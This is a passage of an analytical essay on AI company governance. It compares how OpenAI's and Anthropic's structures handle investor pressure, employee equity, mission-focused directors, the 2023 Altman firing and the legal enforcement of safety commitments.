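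Equity changes how much risk employees want to take. A researcher on a fixed salary has reason to be cautious, because she gains little if the firm triples in value and loses her job if it fails. If most of her pay is in shares, that growth could make her rich. When OpenAI's board fired Altman, outside investors were pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares, and some considered valuing the shares at zero. In February 2024, with Altman back, employees sold shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

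The chapter acknowledges that it is speculating about motives. Some employees probably trusted Altman more than the board, which had explained itself badly, and the prospect of working at Microsoft with all their colleagues made the threat easy to sign. But the argument holds even if some employees signed for reasons other than money. Even if directors exclude investors' interests from their own reasoning, other people can still act on those interests. If enough staff threaten to leave over their shares, keeping those employees becomes necessary for the mission, so even a board that thinks only about the mission has a reason to give way.

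The chapter suggests that firms could pay people in shares that depend on meeting safety goals, but it warns that safety is hard to measure and that a danger may emerge long after the usual three-year award has paid out. It also considers bonds that a company doesn't have to repay if it keeps its social commitments. The company could use the proceeds to pay staff in cash, if enough lenders accepted those terms. The chapter concludes that a society that takes the danger seriously shouldn't leave it to companies' private arrangements.

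This problem remains at both firms, and at Anthropic it could affect the trust itself. The trust's terms let a supermajority of stockholders change it without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) finds nothing in the company's charter that lets other shareholders override the trust, so the mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which it notes is not public. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together will be able to overrule the trust. If so, people whose wealth depends on Anthropic's share price will hold some of that power, although founders who keep their pledges will have less to gain.

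### Directors who can override investors

Fried and Reiter worry about the opposite problem, that directors with a mission will do too much. They call such directors "self-appointed mission guardians" and find only three companies that have had both these directors and profit-seeking investors whose interests may clash sharply with the mission: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

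When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board with power to protect the brand's social mission. For two decades, Unilever and the board settled their disagreements in private. In July 2021 the board announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, several US states sold their Unilever securities, and Unilever lost more market value than Ben & Jerry's was worth. In 2022 Unilever enabled the licensee to keep selling the ice cream permanently. The directors had hurt the investors and brought about the sales they opposed, a combination that Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

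Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023. The board nearly wiped out the investors, Altman stayed, and several of the researchers best known for caring about safety eventually left to start competing companies. They think OpenAI may well have become less safe as a result. During the crisis, an executive told the directors that they could not have a duty to let the company die. One director answered that "the destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission".

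That answer follows from excluding investors' interests, even if it sounds reckless. If a company really were about to cause a catastrophe, its directors ought to be willing to destroy it. Investors' losses would then not be evidence that the arrangement had failed, as Fried and Reiter accept. Their stronger point is that the directors failed by their own standard. Even with OpenAI's rule about which reasons to ignore, a board must still judge whether firing the chief executive will make anyone safer.

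Two failures support few conclusions, especially since one involved ice cream rather than AI. Nobody knows how safe OpenAI would have been if the board had not fired Altman, and another board might have prepared its case better or chosen a different target. The employees' revolt also supports the opposite conclusion, that the directors had too little power. Fried and Reiter don't claim to know whether society would be better off if OpenAI's directors had less protection from investors.

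Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's version, in which stockholders can remove the trust's power. Writing in May 2026, before the founders' special share, they argued that this "kill switch" would deter unreasonable directors, and they did not expect investors to use it when humanity was actually in danger. That expectation assumes much of what defenders of the investor argument have to prove. A supermajority of stockholders might well hold back because they feared public anger or would die too. But in a case like Ledger's, where investors gain and the danger falls mostly on other people, stockholders would have a financial reason to use the switch even when the danger was real.

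They also point out that one careful firm may achieve little if its rivals take the opportunities it gives up. Rules about a single board's reasons for its decisions cannot solve this problem.

### Who can enforce the rules

An attorney general can enforce OpenAI's rule. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, and the state's Department of Justice accepts that OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". The attorneys general can apparently intervene if the Foundation appoints directors who act against the mission, or fails to remove them. Fried and Reiter doubt that the two offices will have the will, means or political influence to do this effectively.

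Anthropic has no such supervisor. Stockholders can sue directors for failing to balance the three interests if together they hold at least 2% of the shares. Once the shares are on an exchange, $2 million worth will usually be enough. Such suits will be very hard to win, for the reasons above, and directors without a conflict of interest are unlikely to owe damages even if they lose. Only the company and large, long-standing groups of stockholders can enforce the trust's terms, according to its legal advisers. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* finds this odd. Stockholders might sue trustees who cost them money, but have little reason to sue trustees who allow something dangerous and profitable.

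| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Investors' money in safety decisions | Excluded | One of three interests to balance |
| Who chooses the directors | The Foundation chooses all of them | The trust chooses a majority |
| Main outside enforcer | Attorneys general of Delaware and California | Stockholders |
| Can endangered people sue under the rule? | No | No |

The last row is the same for both because of Delaware's statute on public benefit corporations. It requires directors to balance the interests of the people a company affects, but provides that directors owe those people no duty on account of those interests. Those people are like the elderly mother in H. L. A. Hart's example, who benefits from a promise made to someone else. The farmer in Malawi is one of the people whose interests Anthropic's directors must balance, but she may not complain if they ignore her, though a stockholder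 may.

Other laws can give the public more protection. California's SB 53 allows penalties against OpenAI if it breaks the safety framework it publishes under that law. But companies write these frameworks themselves, which gives them a reason to promise less. According to Not For Private Gain, the framework that OpenAI wrote for this purpose in May 2026 is narrower and weaker than its existing voluntary one. For example, it applies largely to models that OpenAI releases, while the older framework also covers models it uses internally.

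Under either company's rules, the public's best representative is therefore probably Delaware's attorney general, at least for OpenAI. The attorney general represents all of humanity in this one matter, but can be replaced only by voters in Delaware, a state of about a million people.
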